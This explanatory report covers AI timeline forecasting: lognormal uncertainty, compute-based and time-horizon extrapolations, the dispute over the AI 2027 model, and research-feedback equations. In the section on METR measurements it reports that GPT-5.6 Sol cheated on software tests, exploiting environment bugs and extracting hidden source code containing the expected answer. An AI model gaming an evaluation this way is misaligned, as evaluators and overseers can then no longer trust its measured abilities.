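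The *lognormal distribution* solves this by applying the bell curve to the logarithm of the quantity. The base-10 logarithm of 10³³ is 33, so the forecaster draws a bell curve centred on 33 with a standard deviation of, say, 3. About two-thirds of the probability then lies between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶. Every possible value is positive, and the estimate is as likely to be a thousand times too high as a thousand times too low. The standard deviation of the logarithm is called the *spread*, and in this example it is three orders of magnitude.

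Few people can state a spread directly. Most find it easier to give a low and a high figure and say that they are 80% sure the truth lies between them. For a lognormal distribution, these two figures determine everything else:

median = √(low × high)

spread = log₁₀(high ÷ low) ÷ 2.56.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set most of their inputs this way in *Timelines Forecast*, which forecasts the arrival of the *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One input was the time horizon such an AI would need on METR's software tasks. Lifland's 80% interval for it ran from one month to 1,200 years, with a median of 10 years and a standard deviation of 1.6 orders of magnitude.

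### Multiplying uncertain factors

The lognormal distribution also suits quantities calculated by multiplying several factors, such as the requirements of Cotra's neural network anchors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the factors are lognormal and independent, their product is lognormal too. Even if the factors have other distributions, the product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, provided no single factor dominates.

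The spreads do not simply add, because independent errors partly cancel. Their squares add instead. For three factors that each have a spread of one order of magnitude, the spread of the product is

√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.7 orders of magnitude.

Forecasters who overlook this cancellation can exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose someone wants a cautious estimate of the product and multiplies three high values, each with only a 10% chance of being too low. The result has only about a 1.3% chance of being too low, because all three factors are unlikely to be that high at once.

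When one factor is much more uncertain than the others, it accounts for nearly all of the spread. With spreads of 3, 1 and 1, the combined spread is 3.3, and measuring the two better-known factors perfectly would reduce it only to 3. In the astronomical case, Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty about how fast stars form at roughly one order of magnitude, and the uncertainty about how often life begins at 200 or more. Using better telescopes to measure star formation more precisely would therefore hardly change their conclusion.

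### The mean and the median

A lognormal distribution has a long tail of very large values on the ordinary scale, so its mean is far above its median:

mean = median × 10^(1.15 × spread²).

The mean is about 14 times the median when the spread is one order of magnitude, and about 40,000 times the median when the spread is two. In the second case, 99% of the probability lies below the mean. Lifland gave only a 10% chance that the required time horizon was above 1,200 years, but the mean of his distribution is more than 10,000 years.

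Sandberg and colleagues found the same gap when they combined published estimates of how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains. They chose a value for each factor at random from the literature, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100. Three in ten results were below one.

Both figures are correct. Someone budgeting for many projects whose costs vary this much would need the mean, because a few very expensive projects would make up most of the total. The median is the right figure for estimating when a single project has an even chance of being affordable.

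### From a requirement to a date

The step from computation to a date needs only subtraction and division. Let *R* be the logarithm of the effective compute that the goal requires, *c* the logarithm of the effective compute available now, and *g* the number of orders of magnitude by which it grows each year. After *t* years the available amount has risen to *c* + *g* × *t*. It reaches the requirement when

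t = (R − c) ÷ g.

If *R* follows a bell curve with mean *m* and spread *s*, then *t* also follows a bell curve. Subtracting *c* moves the curve without changing its width, and dividing by *g* rescales it, so the arrival date has

median = (m − c) ÷ g years, and spread = s ÷ g years.

Uncertainty measured in powers of ten therefore becomes uncertainty measured in ordinary years.

The following example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Effective compute is now 10²⁷ FLOP, the median requirement is 10³³, and the spread is three orders of magnitude. The first growth rate in the table is close to Epoch AI's figure for 2020–2025, and the second is close to what Cotra and Davidson had expected.

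| Growth of effective compute, in orders of magnitude a year | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| 1 for four years, then 0.25 | 2 years | 12 years | 27 years |

At one order of magnitude a year, closing the gap of six orders takes six years, with a spread of three years. Halving the growth rate doubles both. (Using the mean requirement instead of the median would give more than 16 years, by which time the chance of arrival is already above 99.9%.)

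In the last row, growth slows sharply after four years. By then effective compute has reached 10³¹, which has about a 25% chance of being enough. The median requirement is 100 times higher, and reaching it takes another eight years at the slower rate. The chance of arrival rises by about nine percentage points in the fourth year and by less than three in the fifth. Without the slowdown, it would have risen by nearly twelve in the fifth year.

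The last two rows have the same median but very different probabilities of early arrival. Steady growth at half an order of magnitude a year gives a 9% chance of arrival within four years, compared with 25% for fast growth followed by a slowdown. Fast growth covers many possible requirements in a short time, which concentrates probability in the near future. When growth slows, the remaining probability spreads over decades.

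Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument about real forecasts in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), where he calls AGI timelines "very lognormal". He expects the rapid growth in training computation to end by about 2030, after which the chance of AGI in any given year would fall steeply. However, the long tail of late dates comes from this slowdown, since a lognormal requirement with steady growth gives a symmetrical distribution of dates, as in the first two rows.

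Uncertainty about the growth rate also lengthens the tail. If steady rates of 1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the median is eight years. The 10th percentile is a little over five years before the median, and the 90th is nine years after it.

### Allowing for years without success

The bell curve in the example gives a 2.3% chance that 10²⁷ FLOP or less would be enough. Effective compute has already reached that level and the goal has not, so the forecaster should remove this 2.3% and scale up the rest until it adds to 100% again. If *F*(*t*) is the original probability of arrival within *t* years, the corrected probability is

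(F(t) − F(0)) ÷ (1 − F(0)).

For four years this gives (25.2% − 2.3%) ÷ 97.7%, or about 24%. The median moves later by only a month or so.

The correction grows as time passes. If growth continues at one order of magnitude a year and the goal has still not arrived after four years, the forecaster rules out everything up to 10³¹. The median is then about three years away, at year 7 instead of year 6. If growth has just slowed to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, the median is about 12 years away, at year 16. A forecaster whose median keeps moving later may therefore be following the rules of probability.

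Removing all of the probability from requirements up to the present level assumes that developers reach the goal as soon as they can afford the computation. If they need several years to gather data or learn how to use it, failure so far does not rule out all of those requirements, so the correction should be smaller. Forecasters can also see what present systems do well or badly, which may justify moving the centre of the distribution.

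Reporting only the point estimate from the first row, six years, would leave out much of what matters for planning. Suppose a government needs four years to write and test safety rules. By the point estimate, it has two years to spare. The corrected distribution gives about a one-in-four chance that the rules come too late, including a 7% chance that the goal is reached within two years. It also gives a 9% chance that the wait exceeds ten years, so a plan that becomes useless if nothing has happened by year 6 would be a poor one.

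### Is the distribution any better than a guess?

The spread of three orders of magnitude is as much a guess as the six years, but a point estimate also assumes a spread, of zero. Sandberg and colleagues argue that people who use point estimates implicitly claim complete certainty about every input. A wide distribution is usually the more honest choice, but forecasters who widen one to be cautious about a late median also raise the probability they give to early arrival. In the example with growth of one order of magnitude a year, increasing the spread from one order of magnitude to three raises the chance of arrival within four years from 2% to 24%.

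The disagreement among published estimates can help set the spread, and Sandberg and colleagues used it this way in their resampling. This disagreement will understate the uncertainty if researchers copy each other's assumptions. Current systems provide another check. A spread of six orders of magnitude would imply a 16% chance that they had already reached the goal, and someone who thinks this was never that likely would need a smaller spread or a higher median.

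The shape of the curve is also open to dispute, because a bell curve's thin tails make very large errors extremely unlikely. In the example, the chance that the requirement exceeds 10⁴² FLOP is about 1 in 740, which is hard to defend for a technology nobody has built. A simple remedy is to reserve some probability for the whole approach being wrong, as Cotra did with her last 10%. Reserving 10% for "no amount of computation is enough" moves the median only from 6 years to 6.4, but the chance of arrival then never exceeds 90%.

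Forecasters can also choose other shapes. A *log-uniform* distribution gives the same probability to every order of magnitude between two limits. It suits someone who can name the limits but has no reason to favour any order of magnitude between them. Cotra used it for the horizon lengths within each of her neural network anchors. A *triangular* distribution peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero at each limit. The next table compares the shapes for growth of one order of magnitude a year. The log-uniform and triangular distributions run from 10²⁷ to 10³⁹ FLOP, and the triangle is drawn on a logarithmic scale with its peak at 10³³.

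| Distribution of the requirement | Arrival within 2 years | Arrival within 4 years | 80% interval | Arrival after 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, corrected for no arrival yet | 7% | 24% | 2.5 to 9.9 years | 2% |
| Log-uniform | 17% | 33% | 1.2 to 10.8 years | 0% |
| Triangular | 6% | 22% | 2.7 to 9.3 years | 0% |

The lognormal and triangular distributions nearly agree except at the far end, so the choice between them matters little for the median or the next few years. The log-uniform distribution more than doubles the chance of arrival within two years. The triangular and log-uniform distributions also treat anything outside their limits as impossible, while the lognormal treats extreme values as very unlikely.

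METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses triangular distributions, which have hard limits, for all its uncertain inputs. One input determines how much more efficient AI software must become to raise the share of AI research tasks that machines can do from 50% to 73%. Its limits correspond to improvements of about 4.5-fold and 67-fold. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, notes that David Rein would choose a narrower range, starting at about 8-fold, so Kwa's model allows some values that Rein would exclude. When informed people disagree about the limits, a distribution without hard limits is easier to defend.

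Most simple calculations, including Kwa's model, also assume that the inputs are independent. If the inputs tend to be high or low together, their errors cancel less. Three independent factors that each have a spread of one order of magnitude have a combined spread of 1.7 orders of magnitude. This rises to 2.4 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and to 3 if the correlation is perfect. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model, which adds up the time AI needs to gain several abilities, draws these times with a positive correlation, because if one ability proves hard to build, the others probably will too.

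None of these choices protects against a mistake in the equation itself. Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which, as he understands them, try to include every major influence on temperature. Hers does not try to include every major influence on when AI arrives, so its distribution does not cover the full range of reasonable dates. Forecasters often widen or shift such results by hand. A single assumption about the form of the model can matter more than the spread of any input. According to METR, one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

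### The dispute over *AI 2027*

An earlier version of that parameter was central to a public argument in 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic had made their forecast to support *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the forecast's code.

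The simpler of the forecast's two models starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The horizon then doubles until it reaches the level a superhuman coder needs. The median time for the first doubling is 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that later doublings would take equally long, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer.

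The table shows how long the doublings take at the low end, median and high end of Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon. The times are based on a working year of 2,000 hours and leave out the model's other adjustments, such as AI's contribution to its own development.

| Required time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
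|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland's uncertainty about the required horizon changes the forecast by more than five years if the doubling time is constant, but by only 13 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the doublings never add up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, however many there are. The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, so any requirement has been met by then.

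titotal objected that the model treated the 10% as a fixed number, although it is one of the most influential in the model. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the series would add up to 90 months, and if it took 20% less, to under 23 months. The starting horizon was fixed too, despite clear error bars in METR's measurements. As a test, a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds*. The median forecast moved only to 2035, and the single most likely date was still in 2026. A model that gives such dates for an AI with almost no ability at all is relying very little on the measured ability of real systems.

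This criticism is strong because the interval from one month to 1,200 years, though it looks extremely cautious, had little influence on the date in nearly half of the simulations. A wider interval for the required horizon would not have fixed this, because the problem was where Lifland and Jurkovic had put the uncertainty. They had allowed for some uncertainty about the form of the curve by giving weight to three versions. Lifland's overall forecast, which also considered factors outside the model, was much less certain than the model's result. Its median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, while the model gave 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2039.

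titotal's own method has a limitation that he acknowledges. He mostly compared curves drawn from the middle value of each input, and with lognormal inputs this can mislead. The forecast's second model includes six delays whose medians, in Lifland's estimates, add up to about 24.5 months. The means of the same six distributions add up to about 68 months, because any of the delays could turn out very long. The median total is also more than 24.5 months unless the delays are perfectly correlated. A run with every input at its median is therefore faster than the typical simulation.

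Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though he thought the alternative titotal proposed was less plausible. He had already begun to revise the model, and the new version gave the 10% figure its own distribution. This and other changes moved the simpler model's median from 2027 to 2029 and the upper end of its 80% interval from 2039 to 2052. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The AI Futures Project's replacement model, released the same month, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, in significant part because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

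Outside readers disagreed about how much the faults mattered. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a model should match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too close a match. This is a fair defence of inputs that nobody can yet measure, such as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, but it defends the fixed 10% less well, because Lifland and Jurkovic could have given that number a distribution without new data.

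## What do measured capability trends imply?

Forecasters can measure what existing systems do and extend the trend, instead of estimating how much computation human-level AI needs. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is expressed in hours of skilled human work and so has no maximum score, whereas an ordinary benchmark stops being useful once systems answer nearly every question correctly.

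### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which here falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the time a task takes a person,

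chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, and a model with a four-hour horizon may finish its work in minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of its paper, reports that the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. It suggests that AI agents fail more often because they can't string many steps together than because they lack the skill for a single step.

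The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects that a system which fails half the time can't really do the task. Horizons are much shorter when higher reliability is required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 99% success at tasks of about seven seconds, though that figure is unreliable because it lies so far from the two points. Still, the 50% horizon is little help to an employer judging which jobs a model can do unsupervised.

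Marcus's objection matters less for the trend, because horizons at 80% success have grown at a similar rate, as Nathan Witkin, a critic of the measure, notes in *Against the METR graph*. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 3.4 doublings longer than its 80% horizon. If both horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, models will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length one to two years after they reach 50%.

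### The measurements so far

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating |

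The horizons down to Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last two come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. But the recent figure depends on a few very imprecise measurements. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 4.2 times in 14 months, or once every 3.4 months, but the two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 give doubling times of 2.1 and 4.8 months.

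The faster pace may also be temporary. Around 2024, developers began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. They could raise that spending quickly while it was a small part of training costs, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up most of them. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project therefore expected growth to slow towards its earlier rate. The forum post gave the same reasoning and predicted the slowdown for 2026 or 2027.

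METR measures a model's horizon by giving it some tasks it can solve and others it can't. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so it had almost no tasks above that length for the best models to fail. Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon even harder to measure. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, and it detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR did not consider either end of the resulting range a reliable measure of the model's ability.

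Measuring time horizons on longer tasks is expensive, since timing a person on a year-long task means paying them for a year. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less stopped measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody could then tell steady growth from the start of an explosion. METR has so far kept going. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers models' ability to contribute to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design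 new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

### Extending the trend

The next table shows how many months it takes to go from a horizon of 16 hours to longer ones. In the last two columns, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | 4 months each | 7 months each | 4 months at first, then shrinking | 7 months at first, then shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
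| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 | 24 | 12 | 21 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 | 49 | 21 | 36 |
| Century of work (200,000 hours) | 13.6 | 54 | 95 | 30 | 53 |
| Infinite | no finite number | never | never | 40 | 70 |

Starting from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, a trend that doubles steadily every four months would reach a working year in August 2028 and a century of work in late 2030. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach those points in the spring of 2030 and the spring of 2034.

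If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

As in the *AI 2027* model, the total time for all the doublings never exceeds ten times the first doubling time, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months if the first doubling takes four months, and after 70 if it takes seven. Forecasters call this kind of growth *superexponential*. It barely changes the date for a one-month horizon, but it brings forward the date for a century of work by two years in the first case and three and a half in the second.

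The AI Futures Project argues that an AI's time horizon can become infinite. Suppose a horizon of one year means that an employer should hire a person for coding tasks much longer than a year and use the AI for much shorter ones. If AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of every length, no finite horizon describes that system, so the trend must reach infinity at some date, which steady exponential growth never does. This is a reasonable argument that the curve eventually bends upwards. It doesn't establish that the bend has begun or that it is smooth, and the project accepts that the change could be a sudden jump. Kokotajlo also leans against treating the recent speed-up as the start of the bend, because scores on other benchmarks, which have no reason to become infinite, sped up as well.

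As a rule of thumb, the project expects a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data begin in 2019, so extrapolating to about 2033 is defensible by that standard.

Some researchers doubt that the trend leads to human-level AI. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that large language models can't get there, however much developers improve them. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't refute him, because it would look the same until the method stopped working. Kokotajlo doubts most supposed limits of current methods because he has watched AI pass many of them in ten years, but he considers two plausible. Current systems need far more data than people do, and they don't keep learning on the job. He argues that AI might speed up research dramatically without overcoming either limit, and that the faster research could then overcome both.

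### How long is a human-level task?

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster must also decide what horizon is long enough, and informed people disagree widely about this. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was ten years at 80% success, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. In working time, these differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. That many doublings would take 25 months at the faster rate and 44 at the slower one. Kokotajlo later asked whether one month was enough, or "do we need 100 years?"

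The answer depends on how much harder real work is than METR's tasks. Witkin lists several differences, which METR has acknowledged. A computer can score every task, so the tasks can't depend much on judgement. None involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Kokotajlo adds that the people who attempted the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, though he guesses that this makes little difference. Lee points out that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

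Some direct evidence from real work has been available since autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore still failed more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Their success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

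In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts that use it badly overstate what AI can do. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. As a rough check, logistic curves fitted to the two success rates OpenAI published for each month give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range OpenAI reported. Still, the curves suggest Naam is right that METR's chart overstates ability and that the 80% horizon is growing more slowly than forecast. At 50% success, however, real tasks may be following a trend much like METR's from a lower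 starting point.

A lower starting point moves the forecast date later but doesn't change the form of the forecast. Lifland set his ten-year requirement high partly to allow for this, because real coding is messier than the tests.

### From a time horizon to the automated coder

The *AI 2027* model started with the time the doublings would take, added a few months for the system to become fast and cheap, and then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up its own development.

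The AI Futures Model of December 2025 relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon doubled three times in a year when effective compute grew tenfold. Getting from 16 hours to a working year takes seven doublings, which require 2.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, that takes 2.3 years. It takes 4.7 years if shortages of chips or money halve the growth rate in orders of magnitude, and 1.2 years if AI-assisted research doubles it. The horizon that the forecaster requires for an automated coder therefore determines how much effective compute is needed, as the brain did in Cotra's model. The model then projects hardware, staff and AI's contribution to research to estimate when developers will reach that amount.

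With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
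| Slower projected growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. The old model assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast forever, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The model also overestimated how much AI systems well short of a superhuman coder would speed up research, and a bug caused about half of that error.

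Only about 0.6 of the five years came from measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland expected. The rest came from changes to the model and its other inputs. The forecast moved from 2027 to 2031 mainly because the forecasters found faults in their own equations, rather than because AI progress had disappointed them.

The new model is still very sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve. Kwa varied one input and got dates from 2028 to 2049. Nobody can yet measure that input, and Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine its value. Kokotajlo's tests gave a narrower range. Switching from superexponential to exponential growth moved his date five years later, to 2034, but an exponential with the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030.

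Kwa's alternative, published by METR in February 2026, doesn't use time horizons. It has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and assumes that software was becoming five times as efficient each year at the start of 2026. Kwa estimates that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks at that point, and projects how that share rises with effective compute. His median date for 99% automation of these tasks is late 2032. That is a broader target than the automated coder, and he chose several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates the last fraction of the work. His result suggests that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require horizons to reach infinity. However, the date depends on his guess about how quickly automation increases as AI improves, and Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on the model, puts little weight on the exact year.

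### If computing power grows more slowly

All of these forecasts assume something about computing power, which can't keep growing at recent rates without ever larger budgets. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what a slowdown would do. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. Since horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

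future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

If the growth rate of computing power halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ mainly in the computation used to train them. Horizons rose with training computation at a similar rate in both families, as the theory predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The authors call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

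They then applied the equation to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth comes after the slowdown begins. Longer targets are also delayed more. Suppose a 16-hour horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every fourteen months after that. It reaches a working month just before the slowdown, with no delay, but it reaches a working year two years late and a century of work six years late.

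Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the possibility that AI's own labour speeds up research without more hardware. Some evidence now suggests that this has started. In a November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR was confident that a recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, progress and computing power are no longer strictly proportional, at least at that company. METR also saw no sign of a serious shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and the projected slowdown would begin later than that anyway.

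### Coding speed and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The one it prefers uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The project assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today and 20 when the automated coder arrives, with the gain (uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in the spring of 2028. The end point has little effect on this date, unlike the required time horizon. An uplift of 32, the median in the full model, would add less than four months.

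The date depends more on today's uplift. If uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves to spring 2030. If it is 4, the average in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the date is autumn 2027. The employees' estimates may well be too high, since an earlier METR experiment found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

The other new method uses revenue. The simple extrapolation is quite sensitive to the growth rate. It gives the end of 2031 if revenue grows 4.1-fold a year, 2030 at sixfold and 2038 at twofold. The August version links revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so that slower AI progress also means slower revenue growth. Revenue at the leading company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The project then guesses how much revenue a company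 would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is evidence that customers find the work useful, which no benchmark can guarantee. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, and nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to the automated coder.

The time horizon, coding uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three. They admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he chose his uplift inputs.

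### The forecasts in 2026

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. The August update changed little, but clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it. Brendan Halstead, who contributed forecasts for the first time, gave a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. With his inputs, the model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, which he considered too confident.

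The newest forecasts are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development on purpose. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In their model, a superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so the new forecast implies that an automated coder will probably exist by the end of 2027 too.

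METR's study of Anthropic prompted the change. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution is therefore five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

This is a large revision to base on one estimate. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent period look faster. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent.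 They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

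## How do models represent AI doing AI research?

Developers now have AI systems write code and run experiments. As these systems improve, they do more of the research, which can bring the next improvement forward. Extending a trend in calendar time leaves out this feedback, so it gives dates that are too late if AI's help is large. Forecasters who overestimate the help, as Lifland and Jurkovic did in 2025, predict dates that are too early.

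Modellers represent the feedback with a *research production equation*, which gives how much progress a given amount of labour and computing power produces. The model that Thomas Kwa published through METR in February 2026 uses one of the simplest versions.

### Kwa's three equations

The model follows five quantities:

- *L* is the human labour that goes into AI research.
- *C* is computing power.
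- *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- *R* is research output.
- *S* is software efficiency, the effective compute that each unit of computing power provides.

Research output depends on the first three:

R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ.

Once AI can do a task, people move to the tasks that remain. If AI does half the tasks, each of the others gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with more labour and more computing power, respectively. The table uses an α of 0.25, which is within Kwa's range.

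| Share of tasks automated | Human labour on each remaining task | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times |

A hundredfold gain in labour raises research output only about 3.2 times. A hundred researchers can't finish in a day what one would finish in a hundred days, because many steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. They also need computing power for their experiments. If ζ is 0.65, ten times as much computing power raises research output 4.5 times, which is more than the hundredfold gain in labour does.

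The second equation turns research output into better software:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β.

More research makes software improve faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The exponent β sets how strong these diminishing returns are. Once software is 100 times as efficient, developers need 4 times as much research output to keep it improving at the same rate if β is 0.3, 10 times as much if β is 0.5, and 100 times as much if β is 1. With β at 0.5, a tenfold gain in software efficiency cancels the whole benefit of automating 99% of research tasks.

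The third equation gives the automated share:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v).

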